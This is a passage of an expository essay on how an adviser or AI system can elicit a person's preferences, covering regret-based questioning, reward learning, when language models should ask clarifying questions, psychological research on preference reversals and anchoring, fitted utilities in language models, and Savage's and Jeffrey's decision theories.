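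Boutilier and colleagues reply that the caution matters little if the adviser can keep asking, since a few well-chosen questions soon reduce the maximum regret. They compared ways to choose the questions. In the simplest, the adviser asks about the number in the customer's utility function with the widest range of possible values, and the answer halves that range. This method comes with a guarantee, but it wastes questions on combinations of features that no product has. A better strategy is to consider only the option with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by most, and to ask about the most uncertain number that contributes to the utility of either.

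In a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, this strategy reduced the maximum regret from about 18 per cent of the best car's utility to under 2 per cent in 80 questions, and almost to zero in 160. In a house-buying problem, it reduced the maximum regret from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions. The customers in both problems were simulated and never made a mistake. Few real customers would answer 80 questions to rent a car, and Boutilier and colleagues suggest that such long interviews suit decisions with high stakes.

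Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, found that an adviser can get stuck if it also chooses questions by their worst-case answers, because every question may have one answer that doesn't reduce the regret. It should still ask a question if the other answer would help. Their most successful strategy weights the improvement from each answer by the probability of getting that answer, so it needs probabilities, but only to choose questions.

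All these strategies look only one question ahead, so they can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, like those about the pension and the tax in the job example. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as a sequential decision problem, but searching through every possible interview quickly becomes impractical.

### Learning which plan is best

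A robot that learns from human ratings faces the same problem with longer plans. Its reward function gives the value of each state. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There is a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has time for only four moves. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

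Their algorithm, Information Directed Reward Learning, draws possible reward functions from the robot's current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. From these candidates, it chooses the two policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then asks the question q that maximises

I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q),

where G is a policy's expected total reward and I is the expected reduction in uncertainty. This applies the idea of estimating only the difference between options to the choice of questions. It isn't quite the expected value of a question, since an answer can reveal a lot about the size of a difference without changing which policy is better.

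In one experiment, a simulated swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the algorithm's policy fell short of the best one by 2.4, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for three other ways of choosing questions. The reward function it learned wasn't necessarily more accurate overall, which supports the idea that an adviser can recommend well while knowing little about most of a person's utilities. But the algorithm took about 40 hours to run, while the others took two or three. On a set of eight standard movement tasks, it did better on average but worse than choosing questions at random in a few.

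### When should a language model ask?

Users often leave out information that a language model needs, and the model can ask for it in ordinary words. Much of the recent work on elicitation is therefore about when a model should stop and ask. The framework in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs the expected value of a question against the burden on the user, although asking may still be polite when no answer could change what the model should do.

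Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this comparison into language-model agents and tested them on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. A common alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level, which ignores how much is at stake. The agents that used the comparison matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty.

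Models that don't make this comparison may ask too many questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tested whether models ask only when they need to. In one of its problems, a group is choosing a flat and the model doesn't know how one person ranks two of the options. If the same flat is best either way, the model should choose it without asking. More generally, the model should act if at least one option is among the best under every set of preferences the group might have. Other problems left out the group's objective or included requirements that no option could meet.

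The models should have acted immediately in half of the 4,320 problems and done something else first in the other half, such as ask a question or propose relaxing a requirement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the wrong response in about 14 per cent of the problems where it should have acted immediately, but in less than 1 per cent of the others. For Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet, the error rates were about 22 and 4 per cent respectively. The models could detect when something was missing but were worse at detecting when it didn't matter. Li and colleagues credit this distinction to Zhang and Choi (2025).

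The instructions account for much of this. In a second set of problems, arranged in pairs that differed in whether the model should act, GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in a pair 77 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent when the instructions spelt out what each kind of answer had to contain. The test is also stricter than a rule based on the expected value of a question, because it requires the model to ask whenever no option is best in every case, however small the possible loss. Under this test, the car adviser would have to ask again after learning that w is above 1/2, to avoid an expected loss of only 0.04.

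A model may also have to choose among many possible questions. *VISTA* (2026) describes a way to adapt a language model to a user's values from a few survey answers. The method selects the question that is most informative about the answers it will have to predict, rather than the one that most reduces its uncertainty about the user's underlying values. It stops asking when the best remaining question is much less informative than the best one was at the start.

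### Wrong answers and new options

These methods depend on people giving accurate answers. Chajewska and colleagues report that many people answer standard gambles inconsistently even after training, and that different ways of asking produce very different utilities for the same person. The order in which an interviewer varies p also affects the result, and the questions may even create the preferences they are meant to measure.

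A wrong answer is particularly harmful if the adviser treats it as certain. Suppose a customer's w is 0.55, which makes B the best car, but the customer mistakenly says that w is below 1/2. The adviser recommends C and calculates that it is at most 0.5 worse than the best car, when C is actually 0.65 worse than B. More questions won't reveal the mistake, because the adviser will now ask only about values below 1/2. Boutilier and colleagues' strategies have the same limitation, because they keep the set of utility functions consistent by never asking a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one.

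An adviser with a probability distribution can allow for wrong answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, a "yes" to the first question raises the average w only to 0.7, and a "no" lowers it only to 0.3. The value of the question falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so it is still worth asking if the burden of asking is less than 0.5. The adviser can also choose questions that are easier to answer. People make most of their mistakes near the point of indifference, and the questions in the prenatal test were on average 0.21 away from that point on a scale from 0 to 1.

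The set of options may also change after the interview. If A is no longer available, a customer who has said that w is above 1/2 should take B, and the adviser doesn't need to ask anything else. If the firm instead acquires a car E that scores 9 for comfort and 0 for economy, the adviser has to ask again, because E is better than A only if w is above 2/3. An adviser that had stored only the average, 0.75, would recommend E without asking, which would be wrong for a customer whose w is 0.6.

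Similarly, if someone opens a path to the pear, the food-collecting robot won't know whether the pear is worth collecting. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be the best way to learn a reward function for other environments, and suggest choosing questions that would help across a range of environments. This means asking more questions now to save some later, so the break-even rule for working values out in advance applies to the pear too.

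Asking more questions doesn't help if the adviser has the wrong kind of utility function. Boutilier and colleagues assume that the adviser already knows which features interact and has to learn only the numbers. The car adviser uses a single w for each customer, but someone may care far more about comfort on a long motorway journey than on short trips around town. If the adviser learns w from that person's motorway hire, it may be confidently wrong about which car they want for a week in town.

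## Do people look up their values or construct them?

An adviser who asks people about their utilities assumes that they already have some to report. Psychologists and economists disagree about where the answers come from. People may store values for the things they care about and look them up when asked, or they may construct a value on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If they construct them, human utility functions are largely on-demand.

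A stored value should stay the same when the question changes. Someone who values a bottle of wine more than a box of chocolates should choose the wine and also name a higher price for it, whichever they consider first. A constructed value can depend on how the question is asked and what came before it, because both affect what the person thinks about. But people can also look up a value and report it carelessly, and a reliable procedure can construct the same value every time. Inconsistent answers are therefore most informative when a theory of construction predicted the direction of the inconsistency. Habits are good evidence that people and animals store some values, so the dispute is about the values people give when they stop to think.

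### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked the same people two questions about the same bets. Each pair of bets had about the same average result, as in this example:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
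| Bigger bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the bigger bet. When they had chosen the bigger bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6 per cent of the time.

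Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could produce this pattern. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and makes random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet and d the share in which both favour the bigger one. Let b be the share in which the student chooses the safer bet but prices the bigger one higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Whatever the two error rates are,

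p(1 − p) = (ad − bc)/((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side has a maximum of 0.25, at p = ½. The answers in the three experiments give values between 0.27 and 0.31, so no combination of true preferences and random mistakes fits them.

Their explanation is that people use different procedures for the two tasks. Someone pricing a bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, and this matters most for the bigger bet, whose prize is far above its average result. In the first experiment, students priced the bigger bets $3.56 above their average results, and the safer bets 7 cents below. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare the bets' odds and losses directly.

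The second experiment supports this account. It used 49 pairs of bets, and 66 students said how much they would pay to play each bet. When the bigger bet also had the larger loss, more students chose the safer one, but the size of the loss made no difference to their prices. More students priced the bigger bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, but the ratio of the prizes had almost no correlation (−0.03) with their choices. If prices and choices both came from one stored value, a change in the prize that altered that value should have affected both.

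The students in those experiments did not play the bets. In the third, 14 undergraduates played for money, after careful instructions and with two chances to revise each answer. When they chose the safer bet, they still priced the one with the bigger prize higher 56 per cent of the time. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic circulated, one student chose a bet with a 400-point prize over one with a 1,600-point prize all three times. He priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. By his own answers, he would pay 550 points for the second bet, swap it for the first and sell that for 400, which would leave him with no bet and 150 points fewer.

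The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter explained how their answers could be used to take points from them, and two refused to change anything. One student defended a price by saying it was less than half of the prize, and had to be reminded that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. Another said he had assessed a bet differently when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something". In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino.

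A defender of stored values can reply that people have one value for each bet but are bad at converting it into dollars. There is some support for this. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) traced most reversals to people setting too high a price on the bet with the larger prize, and only about a tenth to inconsistent choices. But if the reply is right, people don't store prices, and the value that explains their choices hardly responds to the size of the prize.

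### An arbitrary first price

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

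Psychologists call a number that influences a later estimate in this way an anchor. Students valuing a keyboard might have treated the anchor as a clue to its market price or quality. Ariely and colleagues therefore used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which had no market price and which people could sample in full over headphones. In one experiment, 132 participants heard the sound for 30 seconds. Some were then asked whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When they later set the lowest payment they would accept for real, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap did not close over nine rounds.

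The order of the questions mattered too. In another experiment, 90 students set prices for listening to the sound for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some started with the shortest period and some with the longest.

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money to listen longer, as people with a settled dislike of the sound would. But the group that started with the shortest period wanted more for 300 seconds than the other group wanted for 600 seconds.

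Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and is first asked whether they would pay $25. Because $25 falls within their range, their answer may depend on almost anything. If they say yes, they will remember it and later infer that a better wine must be worth more than $25. They have constructed the first value and partly looked up the second. This is caching, but the cached estimate was arbitrary. Ariely and colleagues cite Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of judging by past cases in support of this account. Orderly prices are poor evidence of an underlying utility function, because anyone who remembers their earlier answers and tries to be consistent with them will produce orderly prices.

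If the first answer sets the pattern, later anchors should matter less. In an experiment with 44 students, one group saw anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, for three different sounds, and the other group saw them in reverse order. For the last sound, the students who had started at 90 cents and ended at 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 cents and ended at 90 asked for 45. The first anchor had more effect than the last one, even though it came with a different sound.

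After setting their prices, the 90 students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that they had bought spoiled milk. Neither the anchor nor the order of the questions had a detectable effect on the sound's rank. The students seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how unpleasant the sound was compared with other things, but much less idea of what that was worth in dollars. Anchors also affected choices that didn't involve money. In another experiment, 59 people compared the sound with drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of the sound would put up with it for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those whose first question mentioned three minutes would put up with it for 162 seconds.

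### How strong are the anchors?

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, with similar products and with random numbers from a computer in place of social security numbers. In the original experiment, the correlation between the anchor and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. When 79 students in Los Angeles set selling prices, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. When another 78 students said how much they would pay, the correlations were all close to zero. A further 108 students priced simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and showed no anchoring.

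The sound experiment has fared no better. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated it and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. They also explain why a striking first result deserves caution. Let π be the probability, before the experiment, that the effect is real. Let 1 − β be the chance that the experiment detects a real effect, and α the chance that it reports an effect that does not exist. After a positive result, the probability that the effect is real is

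(1 − β)π/((1 − β)π + α(1 − π)).

If only one in ten such surprising ideas is true, and an experiment has the usual statistical power of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.05, a positive result makes the idea 64% likely to be true. A second, independent positive result would raise this to about 97%, which is why replications matter so much here.

Anchoring also appears in the wider literature, but the effect is weaker. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price. The average was 0.21 for anchors that participants knew to be random, so those anchors accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prices. It was 0.42 for anchors somewhat relevant to the product, such as a price someone else had paid. People who adjust to such a price may simply be learning about the product. Paying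 people according to their answers made no clear difference.

So most people's valuations are less arbitrary than the keyboard prices suggested, but people may still construct them rather than look them up. The students who priced an even chance of $100 or nothing could have calculated a price from those two numbers, without using the random number on the answer sheet. Preference reversals also occur with simple lotteries, and they are much stronger than the effect of the random number. Changing the question can change the calculation itself, by making the prize the starting point. This difference is easier to explain if people construct prices for lotteries by a fairly regular procedure than if they store them.

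### Building a value from memories

People must construct a value for anything they have never come across. In *Online evaluation of novel choices by simultaneous representation of multiple memories*, Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) scanned people's brains while they evaluated unfamiliar foods made from familiar ones, such as a jelly flavoured with tea. Participants had no memory of how tea jelly tasted, but they could remember the tastes of tea and jelly.

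The researchers used repetition suppression. When the same neurons respond twice in quick succession, the second response is weaker. If thinking of jelly produces a weaker response straight after thinking of tea, the two thoughts probably share some neurons. The scans indicated that people mentally built the new food by activating separate memories together in the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in valuation. During this brief construction, new associations appeared between the memories of the ingredients. Barron and colleagues suggest that memories activated together can train the brain's valuation system in place of direct experience.

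This is good evidence about how people can construct a value when they have none stored. But someone choosing between an apple and a banana could remember how much they like each, and research on familiar choices suggests that people often consult memories in these cases too. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* compared two accounts of how people learn from rewards. In one, they keep a running average for each option, much like a cached value. In the other, they recall a few individual occasions and judge by those. The second account fitted both the choices and the brain activity better, even in a task designed to encourage running averages. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers showed participants something that had been present during a single earlier trial, and the reward from that trial then affected the next choice. A running average cannot explain this,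 because a reminder contains no new information about the rewards.

Some evidence for construction comes from choices between familiar foods. The review *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices* describes a model in which people retrieve evidence piece by piece and choose once the total passes a threshold. In one brain-imaging study it covers, activity in the hippocampus was related to how long people took to choose between two familiar foods, as expected if slower choices involve more retrieval. Patients with damage to the hippocampus also had trouble choosing between familiar foods, although they compared numbers as well as healthy people did. The patient result is weaker evidence for construction, because looking up a stored value also uses memory.

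People may both look up their values and construct them. *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* takes up Hastie and Park's proposal that people form a running evaluation as information comes in and store the details separately. For example, a diner might leave a restaurant with an overall impression and a memory of the cold soup. The diner can use the impression to decide quickly whether to return, and the memory of the soup when a friend who loves soup asks for a recommendation.

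### Valuing without a scale

According to the theory of decision by sampling (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006), people have no stored scale of utility. To judge an amount, a person draws a small sample of other amounts from memory and from the situation, and compares the new amount with each of them. The person judges only which of the two is larger, and the value of the new amount is the share of comparisons in which it is larger.

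Suppose the gains that come to mind are £2, £3, £5, £9, £20 and £60. A gain of £10 is larger than four of the six, so its value is 0.67. A gain of £70 is larger than all six, so its value is 1. The first £10 therefore adds twice as much value as the next £60. Economists usually explain this pattern with a utility function that flattens as amounts get larger. In decision by sampling, the pattern arises because small gains are more common than large ones, so an extra £10 passes more remembered amounts at the bottom of the range than at the top. Stewart and colleagues used bank records to confirm that small payments into people's accounts are much more common than large ones. Payments out tend to be smaller than payments in, so a loss of £50 ranks higher among losses than a gain of £50 ranks among gains. That would explain why losses often seem to matter more to people than equal gains.

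The theory also predicts that a person's valuations will change with the amounts they have recently seen. For someone who has spent the morning looking at sums between £50 and £100, £10 may be smaller than every amount in the sample. Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested this by offering groups of people bets drawn from different ranges of gains and losses. When the range of losses was wider than the range of gains, people appeared to give losses less weight than gains. But the groups saw different bets, and André and de Langhe (2021) showed that the effect disappears when the comparison includes only the bets that every group saw. This weakened the theory's strongest experimental support but did not affect its arithmetic, in which remembered amounts, with no stored values, can produce valuations that look as if they came from a utility function.

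### Are preferences discovered with practice?

Charles Plott, an economist who has run many market experiments, accepts that people give inconsistent answers but thinks the inconsistency is temporary. In 1979 he and David Grether set out to show that preference reversals would disappear in a proper economic experiment with real incentives, but the reversals persisted. *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposes the discovered preference hypothesis: people act impulsively when a task is unfamiliar, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, they come to understand what they want and their choices become consistent. At a final stage, they also take account of the rationality of others. On this view, people who are asked only once about an unfamiliar bet answer before they have discovered their preferences.

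Repeated markets offer some support for the view that people discover values they already have. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that after five rounds of an auction people's bids for gambles largely agreed with their choices. But they also found that bidders adjusted their bids towards the previous market price, which Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) call shaping. The bids may have settled down because people were copying the market, in which case they had learned little about their own values.

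Ariely and colleagues designed an auction in which the two explanations predict different results. Groups of six to eight students bid for payments to listen to the sound. The three lowest bidders in each round had to listen, and received the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had started with an anchor of 10 cents and others with $1. Over nine rounds, bids within the groups generally moved closer together, but the two sets of groups stayed apart. The low-anchor groups earned 8 cents a sound on average, and the high-anchor groups earned 59. If practice had been revealing what the sound was worth to people, the two sets of prices should have approached each other. There were only 53 students, and later anchoring experiments have found much smaller effects, so the result needs repeating before it can count as strong evidence. Still, the experiment shows that a defender of discovered preferences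 has to demonstrate that people with different starting points end up with the same values, and not only that their answers become consistent with practice.

The psychologist Itamar Simonson argues in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that researchers have concentrated on choices that are easy to influence and have underrated stable, inherent preferences. People have these preferences before anyone asks about them, and may not discover them until they try the right product. A shopper who doesn't know which pillow to buy may pick the medium one because it is the middle option. The shop could make them choose a firmer one by adding an extra-firm pillow to the range. But whether they sleep well on it depends on their neck, not on which other pillows were on the shelf.

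Simonson's view fits the stable ranking of the sound among other annoyances, which the anchors didn't change. Plott's fits the inconsistencies that disappear with experience. Neither explains as well why gamblers in Las Vegas, with plenty of betting practice and money at stake, still priced one bet higher while choosing another. Construction explains both their reversals and why remembering one occasion can change a choice. The views are compatible if people have stable likes, dislikes and memories, and construct a price or a choice from them when they need one. This matches the division between intrinsic utilities, which an agent can store, and derived utilities, which it has to work out. It also means an adviser should trust some answers more than others. A person who says the sound is worse than spoiled milk is probably reporting something fairly stable, while the same person's price of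 $3.65 depends partly on the previous question.

### Fitted utilities in language models

Researchers have asked the same question about language models, whose answers are much cheaper to collect. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world in short texts and asked models which of two they preferred, over many pairs. They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

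P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is again the area to the left of a point under the bell curve. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The function fitted the answers of more capable models better. These models also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that random answers would produce in a quarter of all triples. Some of the implied values were disturbing. The researchers fitted curves to answers about different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States.

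A good fit does not show that the model stores these utilities. The students' prices for the sound were also orderly, so a utility function would have fitted each group's prices well, but with different numbers for each group. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activations, and did so better in larger models. This suggests that the network computes something like a value when it processes the description, but it does not show that the value was stored beforehand or that it causes the answer. To test whether it causes the answer, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the choices changed as predicted.

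Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks whichever option comes first would count as indifferent. They defend this as a reasonable reading, since a model that has to choose between two equal options needs some way to break the tie. But averaging also removes from the fitted function the kind of dependence on the question that Lichtenstein and Slovic were looking for.

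Later tests have given mixed results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences models express varied a great deal with the format of the question, and that minor changes in method could alter an evaluation's conclusion. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did when they could move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation. The two often agreed, more so in some models than in others, which would be surprising if the stated preferences were only a product of the question. However, the models answered a questionnaire about their well-being inconsistently when it was given in several equivalent wordings.

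## Does decision theory need a complete utility function?

A utility function can fit a language model's answers whether or not the model stores one. Similarly, a decision theorist who attributes a complete utility function to an agent may mean that the agent stores a value for every possible world, that it could compute any of those values on request, or only that it chooses as if it used such a function. People can't store that many values. A robot with 40 stored numbers can compute any intrinsic value on request, but no chess player can compute the value of the opening position. Defenders of the theory therefore often rely on the claim about choices, which is the weakest of the three.

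### Maximising without calculating

Someone who takes the best option out of habit satisfies expected utility theory just as well as someone who calculates. Calculating can even violate the theory, as an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. Suppose turning left is worth 10, turning right is worth 8, and the effort of working out which is better reduces utility by 1. Working it out and then turning left is worth only 9, so an agent that maximises expected utility turns left without working it out.

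This seems to assume that the agent already knows the answer, and in the standard theory it does. An ideal agent is certain of everything that follows from its evidence. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people accept, so an ideal agent would give it at once, but real people would not. Because the ideal agent never has to think, this form of the theory also can't account for the value of computation. Someone deciding whether to spend an evening on calculations about a pension scheme must be unsure what they will show, and the ideal agent never is.

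Schwarz suggests real agents can make up part of the difference by wanting things that are easy to choose. If people attach some value to carrying out their plans, then someone who has decided to walk to the shop maximises utility by continuing to walk, and needn't think again unless something surprising happens. Attaching value to habits, to obeying orders or to copying one's peers has the same effect. Allowing for such values makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a theorist can explain almost any failure to maximise as a preference for routine.

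An agent's actual choices do little to determine its utility function. Suppose a tenant never meets the same option twice. If we assign a utility of 1 to every option they take, 0 to every option they refuse, and any values to the rest, we get a complete utility function that fits all their choices, whatever they were. But it is useless for predicting their next choice or advising them on it. To get a more informative utility function, theorists have to assume that the agent also has preferences about options it doesn't meet.

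### What the representation theorems require

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It concerns gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as bets in a casino. The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions must not reverse the preference. And if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. An agent whose preferences meet these conditions will choose as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function (Binmore 2017, *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*).

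The theorem does not imply that the agent computes anything. But the numbers come from standard gambles, such as a choice between flat B for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome with a 30 per cent chance of the worst. Someone renting a flat will never face that choice. The agent's preferences must also cover every pair of gambles, and there are infinitely many gambles even with three possible outcomes.

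The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1954 to cases without known probabilities, such as horse races. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and the agent's preferences between acts determine its probabilities and utilities. This requires the agent to rank every assignment of consequences to states, including ones that could never occur.

The tenant choosing between a central flat and a suburban one faces two states, since the railway line may stay open or close. There are three consequences: living in the centre, living in the suburbs with trains, and living in the suburbs without them. Each state can have any of the three consequences, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts, and only two of them are real options. One of the other seven gives the tenant a suburban flat with trains if the line closes and without trains if it stays open. Savage's axioms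 still require the tenant to rank this act against all the others. With ten states and ten consequences, there would be ten billion acts. The axioms also require the agent to be able to divide the states ever more finely, so the full list of acts is infinite.

An on-demand agent could reply that it would form these preferences if somebody offered it the acts. That reply again depends on the stronger claim that the agent could compute any value on request. It also depends on the agent reaching the same answer however the question arose, which the evidence on preference reversals makes doubtful for people. Savage considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, but he guessed that this would greatly weaken the theory without making it much more realistic.

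Savage's axioms may still be useful as a check. He mainly meant them to help people find inconsistencies in their own decisions, much as logic helps them find contradictions in their beliefs. A person can use the axioms this way without having ranked all the acts beforehand. If conflicting preferences do harm, for example by letting a trader take money from the person through a series of exchanges, the axioms give the person a reason to revise those preferences.

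### Small worlds

Savage did not think anyone could apply his theory to a whole life. Taken literally, it requires an agent to consider every possible policy for the rest of its life and choose one immediately, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought even planning a picnic this way was beyond human ability. People have to divide the decision into what he called small worlds, which are simplified problems with a manageable number of states, acts and consequences, like the one in the tenant's table of two flats.

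Binmore says this restriction follows from how Savage expected people to reach consistent preferences. They start with snap judgements, check whether these fit together, and revise them until they do. Savage did this himself in Paris, when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to some questions about gambles broke his own axioms, and he changed them. But a person can complete this process only if they can consider in advance everything they might learn.

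If they can't, they may have good reason to change their minds in ways that the theory forbids. Savage's agent responds to news by updating its probabilities by a fixed rule. But suppose a tenant who has never thought about the railway closing reads that it might. They may realise that they have also overlooked the buses, the schools and the value of the flat if they want to move. An on-demand agent is in this position most of the time. Binmore argues that an agent with limited computing capacity would be foolish not to think again in such a position, and that nobody can say beforehand where the new thinking will lead.

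Binmore also stresses that the axioms require consistency but not accuracy. A gambler who feels lucky can place perfectly consistent bets on roulette and be wrong about the wheel. So an agent's estimates may still be poor even if it satisfies the axioms in a small world.

Savage was unsure how people choose their small worlds, and doubted that anyone could write down complete rules for it. He also found a mathematical difficulty, which arises because consequences treated as fixed in a small world are usually uncertain in reality. For example, the value to the tenant of winning the suburban flat depends on whether the trains run. Suppose the tenant thinks the line is equally likely to stay open or close, and that the flat would be worth 3 if the line stays open and 1 if it closes. A bet that pays the flat if the line stays open is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. An unrelated lottery with a probability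 q of winning the flat is worth 2q, because the flat is worth 2 on average. The tenant is indifferent between the two when q is 0.75, so anyone who treats the flat as a fixed prize will conclude that the tenant puts the chance of the line staying open at 75 per cent.

All the tenant's preferences between such bets can satisfy the axioms, so checking for consistency won't reveal the error. The error doesn't lead to wrong choices among these bets, but it does harm when someone uses the 75 per cent figure for another decision, such as whether to invest in a shop at the station.

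Small worlds can also fail because decisions interact. In Pollock's *Against Optimality*, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. To add some numbers, suppose each delivery is worth 10, each trip subtracts 1, and carrying both loads at once does damage that subtracts 5 on average. Carrying either load alone is worth 9, and carrying both at once is worth 14. An agent that compares single actions will overload the truck, although two trips are worth 18.

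The philosopher John Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans instead of actions, but adding an errand to one plan can change which plan is worth more. Suppose a robot can deliver a document to office 1, worth 10, or to office 2, worth 8, and can also recharge its battery, worth 5. Delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth 13, which beats only delivering to office 1. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, but the robot could reverse the comparison again by adding another errand to the office 2 plan. Pollock argues that almost any limited plan can be beaten this way, so the idea of an optimal plan doesn't work outside toy problems. The robot can avoid the reversals by adding the same errands to both plans, as in estimating only the difference between two options. But it still has to know which errands affect the delivery, and it can't check them all.

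### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that does not use complete worlds. The agent assigns a probability and a value to propositions, such as "I take flat B" or "the trains stop". Under Jeffrey's rule for derived utilities, the value of each proposition is the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could be true.

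Suppose the tenant distinguishes three ways in which living in flat B could turn out. The probabilities assume that the tenant takes the flat.

| Proposition | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trains run and the neighbours are quiet | 0.45 | +2 |
| Trains run and the neighbours are noisy | 0.30 | −3 |
| Trains stop | 0.25 | −6 |

The value of taking flat B is 0.45 × 2 + 0.30 × (−3) + 0.25 × (−6) = −1.5. The value of taking it and having trains is (0.9 − 0.9)/0.75 = 0, where 0.75 is the probability that the trains run. The value of taking it and having either noise or no trains is (−0.9 − 1.5)/0.55, or about −4.4.

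None of the three lines describes a complete world. The tenant could divide the last line according to whether a bus replaces the trains, and then divide the results again. In the usual theory, the tenant would have to keep dividing until nothing remained to specify, assign utilities to the resulting worlds, and average the utilities to get a value for the flat. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the tenant can estimate the value of "trains stop" without dividing it. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided further, so the process would never reach a complete world.

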